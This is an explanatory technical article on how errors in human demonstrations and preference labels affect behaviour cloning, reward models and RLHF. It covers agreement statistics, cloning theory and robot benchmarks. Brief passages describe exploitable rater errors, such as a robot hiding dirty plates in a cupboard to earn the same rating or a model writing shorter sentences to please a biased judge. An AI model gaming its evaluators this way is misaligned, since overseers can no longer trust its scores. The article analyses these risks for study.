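# Robustness of learning from suboptimal demonstrations and noisy human feedback

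## Demonstrations, preferences and the errors in them

Learning from demonstrations and learning from human feedback are two ways to train a machine on tasks whose goals are hard to write as a formula. In the first, the machine learns to imitate people performing the task. In the second, the machine performs the task and people judge the results. Developers use both to train robots and to turn language models into assistants. The people are sometimes clumsy, hurried or biased, and they disagree with one another, so the data contain mistakes. A learning method is robust to the extent that the system it produces does the task well despite these mistakes.

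### The basic terms

A household robot might have the job of clearing the dinner table and loading the dishwasher. At each step, its cameras and joint sensors describe the situation, and it chooses an action, such as closing its gripper. The rule it uses to choose, usually a neural network, is its *policy*. For a language model, the situation is the text so far and the action is the next piece of text. A *reward* is a number attached to a step, such as +1 for each plate that reaches the rack and −5 for each breakage. The *return* is the sum of rewards over an episode, which here is one evening's clearing. If the robot loads eight plates and breaks one glass, the return is 3.

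A *demonstration* is a recorded example of someone doing the task, as a sequence of situations and actions. To give the robot a demonstration, a person might steer its arm by remote control. *Behaviour cloning* trains the policy to predict the person's action in each recorded situation. Language-model developers call the same procedure supervised fine-tuning. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes its use as the first stage of training OpenAI's InstructGPT, with contractors writing example answers for about 13,000 prompts.

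A *preference comparison* takes less work, because someone only has to watch videos of two evenings and say which went better. Comparisons also avoid a problem with marks out of ten. Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* that people who agree on which of two answers is better may still give them inconsistent scores. A *reward model* is a second network that learns from many comparisons to score outputs, so training can continue without a person watching every evening.

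Most reward models rest on the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons. It gives each output a score $r$ and makes the chance that a person prefers A to B depend only on the gap between the two scores:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

The function σ is the logistic curve. A gap of 0 gives a 50% chance that a person prefers A, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. The gap is the logarithm of the odds that a person prefers A. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising the average of $-\log \sigma(r(\text{preferred}) - r(\text{rejected}))$. The probabilities depend only on the gaps, so adding ten to every score does not change them.

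The formula assumes that raters err often when two outputs are close in quality and rarely when they are far apart, and that all raters share one set of scores. If half the family wants the plates rinsed before loading and the other half thinks rinsing wastes water, the fitted scores for evenings with and without rinsing come out equal, as they would if nobody had a preference.

### Errors in the action and errors in the evaluation

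Bad demonstrations and bad judgements affect different parts of the data. If someone operating a robot remotely drops a glass, the demonstrated action is wrong. A record that also notes the breakage is still accurate, and a method that uses outcomes can learn from it. Behaviour cloning ignores outcomes, so it trains the robot to reproduce the drop. If a rater prefers the video with the broken glass, the error is in the evaluation. It doesn't change the recorded actions, but it trains the learner to favour the wrong ones.

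Errors can also be random or systematic. A *random error* is equally likely for all outputs of the same true quality, whatever they look like. A rater who accidentally presses the wrong button on one comparison in ten makes random errors. A *systematic error* depends on some property of the situation or output. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists several in preference data: longer answers look more helpful, raters prefer fluent wrong answers to correct ones, and their standards drift over time.

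Some systematic errors are worse than others because the learner can benefit from them. An *exploitable error* is a systematic error in the learner's favour that the learner can produce often enough to be rewarded for it. Suppose the rater's video shows only the table. A robot that hides the dirty plates in a cupboard then gets the same rating as one that loads the dishwasher, and it can do so every evening. If the same rater is too generous to evenings filmed in sunlight, that error is also systematic, but the robot can't exploit it because it doesn't control the weather. Exploitability also depends on the learner, since a weak policy that never discovers it can hide the plates gains nothing from the rater's limited view.

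Teachers can disagree without any of them being mistaken. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven students of English and psychology read 60 pairs of machine-written short stories and chose the better story in each. Any two readers agreed on 51.9% of their overall choices, close to the 50% expected by chance. Carelessness does not explain this well, because all seven voted the same way on three pairs where one story was clearly better, and most readers' overall choices followed their own judgements of particular qualities, such as engagement or authenticity, fairly consistently. They weighed those qualities differently. However, the students could not declare a tie, so some of the disagreement may come from readers who had no preference but had to choose.

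The same experiment also revealed a systematic error. An automated judge built from language models favoured the story from the "reasoning" model, which was trained to think at length before answering, in 98.3% of pairs, while readers gave those stories 55.2% of their votes. The judge tended to give higher marks to stories with shorter sentences, most strongly for engagement (a correlation of −0.70). Sentence length cannot be the whole cause, because in one group of 20 pairs the lengths barely differed and the judge still chose the reasoning model 19 times. But if it is part of the cause, a model trained against this judge could exploit the error by writing shorter sentences.

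Preference data rarely show which kind of error they contain. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) notes that a typical dataset holds a prompt, the candidate responses and a label for the chosen one. Developers commonly assume a fixed underlying preference and treat all disagreement as noise around it, but records from a rater whose standards shifted with mood or fatigue would have the same form.

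Repeating a question helps identify inconsistent raters. *RobotEQ 3.0* (2026) shows people a scene with several candidate robot actions, asks which are most appropriate, and later repeats the question. It then weights each person's answers in proportion to their consistency. This reduces the influence of erratic raters, but someone who is consistently wrong keeps full weight. The weighting also cannot detect when raters interpret a question differently, because each can still answer consistently. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of one rater who takes "helpful" to mean informative and another who takes it to mean emotionally supportive.

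### Three arrangements behind "offline" and "online"

The harm an error causes depends on who judges the learner's own behaviour and when. People often use "offline" and "online" without distinguishing three different arrangements.

**A fixed dataset.** Training is *offline* when the learner uses only behaviour and feedback recorded beforehand. Behaviour cloning and Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) both work this way. DPO trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. It replaces the score $r$ in the Bradley–Terry formula with $\beta \log \big(\pi(y|x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\big)$, as Chittepu and colleagues set out. The log ratio measures how much more likely the trained policy $\pi$ is than a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ to give response $y$ to prompt $x$, and the constant $\beta$ sets the scale.

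The learner can produce its own outputs during training while a frozen reward model scores them. In the final stage of InstructGPT's training, the policy answered prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm made high-scoring answers more likely. To limit over-optimisation of the reward model, Ouyang and colleagues added a *KL penalty*, which grows as the policy's output distribution moves away from that of a starting model. The human judgements used to train the reward model were all collected before this stage, though many people would call it online training.

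In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used sixteen experts' comparisons of pairs of long research reports to train a model to write marking criteria for each question. A language model then applied those criteria to the reports that a research agent produced during its training. The experts did not compare any of the agent's reports.

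With **fresh judgement**, people judge the learner's current behaviour. The family watches tonight's clearing and says whether it was better than last night's, and their answer shapes tomorrow's policy. InstructGPT's developers could get closer to this by collecting new comparisons of the latest policy's outputs and training a new reward model on them, but most of their comparisons came from earlier policies trained only on demonstrations.

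*Online feedback* means any score or judgement on outputs that the learner itself produces during training, so it includes both the frozen scorer and the watching family. In a fixed dataset, the cupboard trick matters only if someone recorded it. With online feedback, the robot can discover the trick during training, and a frozen scorer that was never trained on it may keep rewarding it until training ends. A person watching the robot has a chance to notice the trick, but a person with the same narrow camera view will make the same mistake every evening.

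### How noisy human data are

The best-known agreement figures come from Ouyang and colleagues' work on InstructGPT. The contractors who produced its training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, and a separate group who had produced none of the data agreed 77.3% of the time. Later studies have found both lower and higher rates.

*TaP* (2025) measured agreement of nearly 80% between people on 300 pairs of responses. Experts who compared research reports for Lv and colleagues agreed on 71.4% of judgements over 5,651 pairs. Two people choosing at random between two options would agree half the time, so researchers often report kappa, the share of the possible improvement over chance that raters achieve. Kappa for the research reports was 0.43 overall, ranging from 0.50 on law and regulation to 0.35 on the arts.

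Lv and colleagues treat the experts' agreement rate, 71.4%, as a practical upper bound on how well any model trained on these labels could predict them. That is too pessimistic unless all the disagreement comes from pairs on which the experts are evenly split, because each label is a majority vote of at least three experts. If every pair were equally hard and the experts erred independently, each expert would pick the better report about 83% of the time. A majority of three would then pick it about 92% of the time, and a perfect scorer would match the label equally often. With the same agreement rate, the labels could therefore be mostly right or often arbitrary.

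Agreement rates also depend on how ties are counted. In *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's test of models on professional work, graders compared a model's work with a human expert's. Each verdict was scored 1 for the model, 0 for the human or 0.5 for a tie, and agreement between two graders was one minus the difference between their scores. A tie and a firm choice thus counted as half an agreement. Agreement on this measure was 70.8%, and it was higher when the model was weak and its work easy to tell from the expert's. Counting a tie and a firm choice as a full disagreement would give a lower rate, perhaps much lower. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), 63% of the disagreements between raters were between a tie and a firm choice.

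Very high agreement figures usually come from data that has been filtered. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, report a kappa of 0.89 for an NVIDIA dataset of more than 40,000 comparisons. This kappa penalises large disagreements more than small ones. They had collected three to five judgements per comparison, kept the three that agreed best, and dropped comparisons where even those three were far apart. Such figures can hide a lot of disagreement between raters. The filtered preference version of the dataset's predecessor, HelpSteer2, has a kappa of 0.88, but *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that HelpSteer2 raters disagreed about which response was better in 24% of examples, even after setting aside cases with only ties or slight preferences.

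People also change their own judgments when asked again. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged 75 pairs of chatbot answers again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 68% of cases. The rate was 74% where they had first called one answer much better and 59% where they had called it slightly better. The sample is small, but participants reversed more often on close calls, roughly as Bradley–Terry predicts.

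Other inconsistencies fit the formula less well. Ghafouri and colleagues found a rater who scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. In a second dataset, where people rated how harmful various requests were, the less consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points lower on average. Leaving out the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the requests. The inconsistent raters in that dataset tended to be more lenient, so their errors would not average out. Part of the link may be arithmetic, since someone who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. The consistent raters were also not necessarily right.

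Some errors come from the working conditions of the people who supply the data. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026), published by 404 Media in September 2026, reports on contractors who rate and critique ChatGPT's answers. Their instructions forbid them to use AI, and two of them said that colleagues had lost their jobs for doing so. Another contractor admitted using it and shared a termination letter. Another source, who had worked on models for several companies, described choosing answers at random or picking the worst one on purpose. The sources are anonymous, and their accounts do not establish how common AI use or this kind of rating is.

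The two practices would do different kinds of damage. Raters who choose at random add random errors. Perhaps surprisingly, so does a saboteur who always picks the worse answer, because those errors don't depend on the answer's length or style and so give the learner no feature to exploit. Judgements copied from a language model carry that model's systematic errors, and they can make the data look cleaner. In *TaP*, language models agreed with one another more than 90% of the time, more than people did. They also matched the human raters about as well as those raters matched each other, so copying might have done little harm on that material. On the short stories, however, all five versions of the automated judge shared the preference that the readers lacked, so a check only for disagreement between raters would have missed it.

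### What counts as robust

Judging robustness requires a *true score*, which measures performance by the intended standard rather than the one used in training. For the robot, it might be the share of dishes that end up clean, unbroken and in the right place. The true score must also be compared with a baseline. Suppose the robot handles 40% of the dishes correctly before training and 65% after training on faulty data, while the person who gave the demonstrations handles 70% and a robot trained on clean data handles 85%. The robot trained on faulty data is 25 points better than the starting model and 5 points worse than the demonstrator. It is also 20 points worse than the robot trained on clean data, so the errors removed nearly half of the available improvement. A paper could report all these numbers correctly and call the result either robust or fragile, depending on which baseline it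 used.

How often people prefer a model's answers depends on the baseline. Ouyang and colleagues found that people preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to those of GPT-3, its starting model, 85% of the time. The figure fell to 71% when GPT-3 had a few worked examples in its prompt, although InstructGPT was the same in both comparisons.

Improvement over the starting model is also weak evidence that the feedback was good. Lv and colleagues found that a set of general marking criteria written by people matched the experts' preference between reports 48.8% of the time, no better than chance. Training a research agent on those criteria still raised its benchmark score from 41.8 to 42.9, while training on criteria learned from the experts' comparisons raised it to 49.3. Language models grade that benchmark, so even the larger gain does not measure improvement by the experts' own standard.

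Comparison with a model trained on clean data is the most informative and the hardest to obtain, because nobody has a large set of human preferences known to be free of error. Researchers often treat existing labels as correct and corrupt a known share of them, most simply by flipping labels at random. They can then measure the effect of errors, but only of the kind they added.

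## What a learner gets from copying imperfect demonstrations

Behaviour cloning ignores outcomes, so it copies a demonstrator's mistakes as well as good actions. But the cloned policy can perform better than the demonstrator or much worse, depending largely on how the errors are distributed and how the policy turns its predictions into actions.

### The cloning loss and its minimum

Given $N$ recorded pairs of a situation $s_i$ and an action $a_i$, behaviour cloning looks for the policy $\pi$ that minimises

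$$L(\pi) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \pi(a_i \mid s_i)$$

The loss is low when the policy gives high probability to the recorded actions. Write $p(a \mid s)$ for the share of the time that action $a$ follows situation $s$ in the data. The average loss in that situation is then

$$-\sum_a p(a \mid s)\log \pi(a \mid s) = H(p) + \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, \pi)$$

The entropy $H(p)$ measures how varied the recorded actions are and does not depend on the policy. The KL divergence measures how far the policy's distribution is from the data's, and it is zero only when the two are equal. With enough data and a flexible enough network, the best policy is therefore $p$ itself, a mixture of everything the demonstrators did in that situation. If the demonstrators put the wine glasses on the bottom rack a quarter of the time, the clone will too.

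Suppose a task has ten steps, with five possible actions at each step, and a single wrong action ruins the episode. A demonstrator takes the right action 60% of the time and each of the four wrong ones 10% of the time. They complete $0.6^{10}$, or about 0.6%, of episodes, and so does a clone that samples from its learned distribution. The clone's loss is 1.23 per step, the lowest possible on these data. A policy that took the right action 90% of the time and split the rest evenly would complete 35% of episodes, but its loss would be 1.54, so further training on these demonstrations would make it worse at the task.

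### Taking the likeliest action

The clone has still learned which action is commonest. If it always takes that one, it completes every episode.

Developers can also move the clone part of the way toward always taking its most likely action by lowering the *sampling temperature* $\tau$. The usual method raises each probability to the power $1/\tau$ and rescales the results to sum to one. A temperature of 1 leaves the distribution unchanged. At 0.5, the probability of the right action rises from 60% to 90%, and the clone completes 35% of episodes. At 0.25 it completes 97%, and near zero it almost always takes the most likely action.

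A demonstrator who is usually wrong can still produce a perfect policy if, at every step, the right action is more common than any single wrong one and the learner takes the most common action. But suppose that at step seven the demonstrator takes one particular wrong action 40% of the time and the right one 30% of the time. Sampling then completes about 0.3% of episodes, and taking the most likely action completes none. Lowering the sampling temperature toward zero removes random errors, but it also makes the learner consistently repeat a systematic error that is more common than the right action.

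Copying the teacher's most common action can fail even when the teacher makes no mistakes. In *Learning from an Imitable Teacher* (2026), a robot learned from an automated teacher that sometimes paused for 13 to 25 steps to let things settle. These pauses were longer than the student's eight-step horizon, and the student stalled where the teacher had paused. During a long pause, the scene barely changes and waiting is by far the most common action, so a student that copies the teacher can keep waiting indefinitely.

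### Models that outperform their teachers

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) say that a model transcends the experts who produced its data if it scores higher on average than the best of them. They prove that a model sampled at temperature 1 cannot do this if all the experts contribute equally in every situation. The model's distribution is then the average of the experts' distributions, so its expected score is the average of their scores, which cannot exceed the best expert's score.

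At low temperature, a learner can outperform the experts it copies. The simplest case in the proofs is an expert who acts at random some of the time and perfectly otherwise. The 60% demonstrator is such an expert, acting at random half the time. The result also holds for a group in which each expert is perfect on one kind of problem and random on the rest. On any given problem, the random answers are spread out, so the one competent expert's answer is the most common.

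Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on chess. They trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on human games from the site lichess.org. They trained one model on games by players rated up to 1000, another on players up to 1300 and a third on players up to 1500. The training data listed the moves as text, without the board or the rules. Each model played 100 games against each of three levels of the chess program Stockfish, at temperatures from 0.001 to 1.5. At 0.001, the models trained on players up to 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. The model trained on players up to 1500 did not surpass those players.

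Most of the improvement came from a small number of positions. For the model trained on the weakest players, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the estimated chance of winning by about 2 percentage points per move on average, and by more than 5 points in some positions. This fits the idea that weak players usually choose sensible moves but blunder in different ways at critical moments.

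Zhang and colleagues suggest that the third model failed to improve on its data because a 1500-rated player does not resemble a 2000-rated player who makes random errors, whereas a 1000-rated player does resemble a 1500-rated player who makes them. As expected if they are right, players' moves in common positions varied less in the datasets with higher rating limits. However, the model may instead have stopped at around 1500 because a model with only 50 million parameters cannot play much better than that without seeing the board.

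Later work used simulated experts whose errors the researchers could control. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) invented a large set of facts about fictional entities. Each expert knew 20% of the facts and held a randomly chosen false belief about each of the others. A small language model trained on text from 100 such experts answered more than 80% of questions correctly at temperature 0, but did little better than a single expert at temperature 1. At temperature 0 the model gives its most probable answer, which is usually the true one because about twenty experts agree on it, while the other eighty are spread across many false answers.

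In practice, non-experts often share the same misconception. Abreu and colleagues describe another way to outperform every teacher, which works if people mostly write about what they know. Suppose a lawyer and a cryptographer are each right 90% of the time on their own subject and 30% of the time on the other's. On a test that covers both equally, each scores 60%. If each writes only about their own subject, a model that copies both scores 90%, even at temperature 1. Zhang and colleagues' impossibility result does not apply, because the two no longer contribute equally to every question. The method requires that whoever is better on a question tends to supply more of the examples about it, but on the internet the people who post the most are not always the best informed.

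A model might also combine facts when no single expert knows them all. If one expert knows where a woman works and another knows which city her employer is in, the model may be able to name the city she works in. Taking the most common answer can't do this, because nobody in the data has answered the question.

### Mistakes that compound

The discussion so far assumes that the clone faces the same situations as its demonstrator, but in practice the clone's own actions determine what it sees next. If the household robot's arm drifts two centimetres to the left, the camera shows the plate from an angle that is in none of the demonstrations. The robot's next action is then more likely to be wrong, and may lead to an even less familiar situation. Researchers call this *compounding error*, and it affects clones of perfect demonstrators too.

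Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed how bad it can get. Suppose the clone disagrees with the demonstrator with probability $\varepsilon$ per step in the situations the demonstrator visits, and each step costs between 0 and 1. Over $T$ steps, the clone's total cost $J(\pi)$ satisfies

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon$$

where $J(\pi^*)$ is the demonstrator's own cost. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, note that the bound is tight, in the sense that some tasks really do produce quadratic growth. One factor of $T$ comes from the number of chances to make a first mistake, and the other from the number of steps that a first mistake can spoil.

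If the clone has an error rate of 1% per step and recovers immediately from every mistake, it makes 0.1 mistakes on average in ten steps and 1 in a hundred. If it errs at every step after its first mistake, the averages are 0.5 and 37, so a task ten times as long leads to about seventy times as many mistakes. A teacher can reduce this growth by labeling the situations the learner itself reaches during training, but a fixed dataset doesn't include these labels.

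The quadratic bound takes the error rate per step as given. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, instead asked how close a clone gets to its demonstrator after $n$ demonstrations. They assumed that the demonstrator always takes the same action in the same situation and that the set of policies $\Pi$ available to the learner includes the demonstrator's. With probability at least $1-\delta$, cloning with the logarithmic loss above then gives

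$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi) \le 8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

Here $J$ is the expected return, so higher is better, and $R$ is the range of possible returns. The number of steps, $T$, does not appear in the bound, but if each step can earn up to one point, $R$ equals $T$ and the bound grows linearly with $T$, not quadratically.

The proof counts episodes in which the clone departs from the demonstrator at any point. Until the first departure, the two visit the same situations, so the chance of a departure is the same whichever of them is acting, and a departure can lower the episode's total reward by at most $R$. The result also depends on the policy using the same parameters at every step, as modern networks do. If each step had a separate policy, $\log|\Pi|$ would grow with $T$, and the bound would again grow quadratically. This explains why *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*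 (2020) could prove that, without further assumptions, no algorithm avoids quadratic growth.

For imperfect demonstrators, the more important assumption is consistency. The theorem allows the demonstrator to be bad at the task, but only in the same way every time. When the demonstrator's actions vary, Foster and colleagues show that the gap generally shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ instead of $1/n$, so halving it can take four times as many demonstrations instead of twice as many. The term this variation adds depends on how much the choice of action affects the return. It is zero if the demonstrator alternates between two equally good ways to hold a plate, but may be large if they alternate between a firm grip and a loose one.

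These guarantees fit language models better than robots, because a language model can pick exactly the same word as the demonstrator, while a robot never reproduces a joint angle exactly. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) shows that errors can then grow exponentially with the length of the task, even when the physical system is stable by itself. This happens because the system and an imperfect policy form a feedback loop. If the policy's responses enlarge every deviation by 10% per step, one millimetre becomes about 12 centimetres after fifty steps. Exponential growth is the worst case. When Foster and colleagues cloned a policy for a simulated walking robot, which also has continuous actions, the gap between the clone and its teacher did not grow with the length of the episode.

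Faultless demonstrations can make compounding error worse because they never show how to recover from a mistake. According to *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, data that cover enough of the possible situations avoid the problem even in unstable systems. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) recommends deliberately exploratory data for the same reason, along with policies that commit to several actions at a time. *Learning from an Imitable Teacher* likewise modified an automated teacher to shift its grasp by up to 6 millimetres and to start some movements out of line so that it could demonstrate the correction. A clumsy person who recovers well may provide similar examples unintentionally, although the learner also copies the mistakes.

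### Two good styles and one bad average

Suppose a vase stands between the robot and the dishwasher. Half the demonstrators turn the arm 30 degrees left to avoid it, and the other half turn it 30 degrees right. Because a robot's actions are continuous, developers often train it by minimising the squared difference between its action and the recorded one. The single prediction that minimises this loss is the average of the two turns, which sends the arm straight into the vase.

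The logarithmic loss avoids this if the policy can represent both options, each with a probability of one half. Several kinds of robot policy can do so. Policies with a mixture output predict a few candidate actions and a probability for each. Others take a random code as an extra input and can produce different actions for different codes. Diffusion and flow policies start from random noise and turn it step by step into an action. Many of these policies also predict a short sequence of actions at once, which makes the robot less likely to start left and then switch direction.

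In *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning*, Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) trained policies for a surgical robot on demonstrations of two ways to grasp tissue. A policy trained to predict a single action averaged the two and never succeeded. A policy that took a random code as an input learned only one of the grasps and succeeded 85% of the time. To succeed, the robot only had to pick one grasp and keep to it. Knowing only one grasp can still be a weakness if an obstacle later blocks it.

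Policies that represent many styles can also produce actions that belong to none of them. On two simulated navigation tasks with sixteen valid routes, Datres and colleagues found that such policies covered nearly all the routes but succeeded only 37% to 52% of the time. A diffusion or flow policy usually maps noise to actions continuously, so as the noise moves from values that lead left to values that lead right, the action has to pass through the middle. If the map is steep there, few samples land in the middle. On two simpler tasks where the learned maps were steep, a flow policy succeeded at least 99% of the time.

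It is less clear how often real data contain conflicting styles. Datres and colleagues estimated the number of distinct options per situation in five popular simulated benchmarks and got values between 1.0 and 1.2. Their estimate for the tissue-grasping data reached 2.3 when they compared longer sequences of actions. *Much Ado About Noising* (Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues, 2025) compared flow policies with single-prediction policies across 28 benchmarks, using the same network designs for both. The two performed about equally well on most tasks, and flow policies did better mainly on tasks that needed high precision.

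Pan and colleagues also had the flow policy take the average of 64 sampled actions. Its success at hanging a tool on a hook fell only from 80% to 76%, though averaging should have caused a much larger drop if the policy had learned incompatible styles. They attribute the flow policies' lead to repeated refinement of the action and to noise added during training. When they replaced the human demonstrations of that task with data from a deterministic policy, the lead shrank from 20 points to 8. Variation between human demonstrations may therefore explain part of the lead.

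### Robots that learn from people of mixed skill

The standard early evidence on mixed human skill comes from the robomimic benchmark. In *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021) had six people remotely control a simulated robot. Two were experienced, two adequate and two inexperienced, and each gave 50 demonstrations per task. The weaker operators took longer, wasted more movement and missed more grasps. In the Can task, the robot moves a drinks can between bins, and in Square it fits a square nut onto a rod. The table gives the percentage of successful attempts for plain cloning and for a version whose network retains information from earlier steps.

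| Demonstrations | Can, plain | Can, with memory | Square, plain | Square, with memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 from experienced operators | 83.3 | 99.3 | 58.7 | 66.0 |
| 100 from inexperienced operators | 56.7 | 92.0 | 22.0 | 39.3 |
| Both sets, 200 in total | 76.0 | 100.0 | 46.7 | 73.3 |
| 200 from one experienced operator | 95.3 | 100.0 | 78.7 | 84.0 |

Adding the inexperienced operators' demonstrations to the experienced operators' made plain cloning worse but improved the version with memory. People act partly on what they have just done, and memory lets the policy take that into account. It may also help the policy identify from recent movements which kind of operator it is copying. Even with memory, the policy scored 11 points lower on Square when trained on the mixed set than when trained on the same number of demonstrations from one skilled person. Methods that estimate each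 demonstrator's skill are meant to close this kind of gap. Replacing the mixture output with a single prediction cut success by more than half on a two-armed task with data from all six operators.

These figures are optimistic, because Mandlekar and colleagues tested each policy throughout training and reported its best result. Developers without a simulator often choose the version with the lowest loss on held-out demonstrations. Using that method, or taking the final version, gave success rates 10% to 100% lower. A policy that predicts the demonstrator better can still do the task worse, as in the ten-step example.

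Later methods are designed to make cloning less sensitive to errors. In *Robust Imitation Learning from Corrupted Demonstrations*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2022) split the data into small random batches and train on the batch with the median loss, so that a few extreme examples have little influence. On a simulated hopping robot, their method's performance barely changed when they corrupted up to 20% of the data, while plain cloning deteriorated sharply. Their theory covers arbitrary errors in less than half of the data, so it doesn't cover a clumsy habit that most demonstrators share.

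*Counterfactual Behavior Cloning* (Sagheb and Losey, 2025) lets the learner replace each recorded action with a nearby one if that makes the whole dataset easier to explain with a simple, confident policy. If someone learning air hockey keeps hitting the puck slightly off-centre, the robot can learn to hit it in the middle. The method did better than existing ones in tests with data from 20 people. Designers must choose how far an action may move, because a small limit leaves large mistakes in place and a large one can produce behaviour that nobody meant to teach. Sagheb and Losey also assume that everyone is trying to teach the same task.

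A teacher's success rate doesn't show how well a student can copy it, because even a skilled teacher may leave no room for the student's errors. The automated teacher in *Learning from an Imitable Teacher* released a part by opening its gripper all at once. The student opened its gripper one step early and slightly out of position, and the jolt turned the part by 12 to 15 degrees, more than the 10 degrees the task allowed.

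### Language models fine-tuned on imperfect examples

Supervised fine-tuning uses the same loss, so a language model also learns the mistakes in its examples. In 2023 Burns and colleagues described an apparent exception, *weak-to-strong generalization*, in which a large model trained on labels from a smaller or less capable model outperforms that model. Voting among many teachers cannot explain this, since there is only one supervisor and its errors may be consistent. The student can do better only where it doesn't fit the labels, perhaps because it already represents the intended task well and learns it more easily than the supervisor's particular mistakes. If so, training for longer on the same labels could remove the advantage.

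The kind of error also matters in fine-tuning. In *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Li and Sen added wrong labels, bad grammar and typos to the training data of five language models on four tasks. Wrong labels generally did the most damage, while the other two occasionally helped a little. A misspelt film review usually keeps its correct label, but a wrong label changes what the model learns to predict.

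A low training loss does not show that a teacher was a good choice. *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?* (2026) compares language models as teachers for agents that type commands into a computer. The best student learned from DeepSeek-V3.2, whose behaviour was the hardest to imitate as measured by training loss. Students of Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen3.5-Plus, which were the easiest to imitate, did worse. The paper attributes this to useful habits that the harder teacher had and the student lacked, such as observing systematically, though a comparison of a few teachers cannot rule out that other differences between them explain the result. This finding need not conflict with the case of the robot that stalled, because the language model could learn an unfamiliar habit from more examples, whereas more examples of the same pauses would not have shown the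 robot when to move.

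## Telling better demonstrations from worse ones

Plain cloning gives every recorded action the same weight, whoever performed it. To favour the better demonstrations, a developer needs information that the cloning loss leaves out, such as a small set of examples known to be good, the identity of each demonstrator, or a ranking of whole episodes.

### When bad data does harm

In *Theoretical Analysis of Offline Imitation With Supplementary Dataset*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2023) worked out what a learner risks by cloning everything. Suppose experts supplied a fraction $\eta$ of the demonstrations and a worse policy supplied the rest. Up to constant factors, the clone's average return falls short of the experts' by at most

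$$(1-\eta)\,(V_E - V_B) + \text{a term that shrinks as the data grow}$$

where $V_E$ and $V_B$ are the average returns of the experts and the worse policy. If experts load 85 dishes correctly, the others load 45, and a tenth of the data comes from experts, the first part is 36 dishes. Collecting more of the same mixture does not reduce it. Li and colleagues also construct a task where the shortfall really is about this large.

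Wrong actions do harm when they occur in situations that the experts also visit. The theory treats each situation separately, so in it, mistakes in situations the experts never visit do no harm. For example, demonstrations of bumping into hallway furniture do not affect a robot that stays in the kitchen. But a neural network shares parameters between situations, so mistakes in one may still have some effect on its behavior in others.

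Results on simulated walking robots matched the theory's predictions. Cloning everything beat cloning a single expert run when the extra data were another agent's full learning history, which included many expert-level runs. It did worse when the extra data included copies of expert runs that kept the same situations but had noisy actions.

### Weights from a few trusted examples

Weighted cloning multiplies each example's term in the loss by a weight. Li and colleagues get the weights from a classifier $c$ trained to tell trusted examples from the full dataset. With unlimited data, its output for a situation and action is

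$$c(s,a) = \frac{d_T(s,a)}{d_T(s,a) + d_U(s,a)}, \qquad w(s,a) = \frac{c(s,a)}{1-c(s,a)} = \frac{d_T(s,a)}{d_U(s,a)}$$

Here $d_T$ and $d_U$ are the frequencies of that pair in the trusted and full data. If setting a plate upright makes up 2% of the trusted actions and 0.5% of all actions, the classifier outputs 0.8 for it, and its weight is 4. An action that makes up 0.1% of the trusted data and 1% of the full data gets a weight of 0.1. After weighting, the full dataset has the same mix of actions as the trusted one.

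That is useful only if the classifier generalises. Suppose the trusted demonstrations never show a blue plate. A classifier that treats every situation separately gives all blue-plate examples a weight of zero, and Li and colleagues prove that weighted cloning then produces the same policy as cloning the trusted examples alone. A classifier that treats a blue plate as similar to a white one can recover the good blue-plate examples. In Li and colleagues' experiments, performance depended heavily on a penalty that stopped the classifier's output from changing too sharply between similar inputs. *How to Mitigate the Distribution Shift Problem in Robotics Control* (2026) adds that the classifier tends to become biased when the other data far outnumber the trusted examples.

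The untrusted data usually include good examples, which a classifier trained to reject all untrusted data would wrongly reject. *Discriminator-Weighted Offline Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations* (Xu, Zhan and colleagues, 2022) corrects for this using an assumed ratio of good to unlabelled examples. It also gives the classifier the current policy's probability for each action as an input. An untrusted example with classifier output $d$ gets weight $1/(1-d)$. The method limits $d$ to between 0.1 and 0.9, so these weights range from about 1.1 to 10, and even the lowest-rated example keeps some influence.

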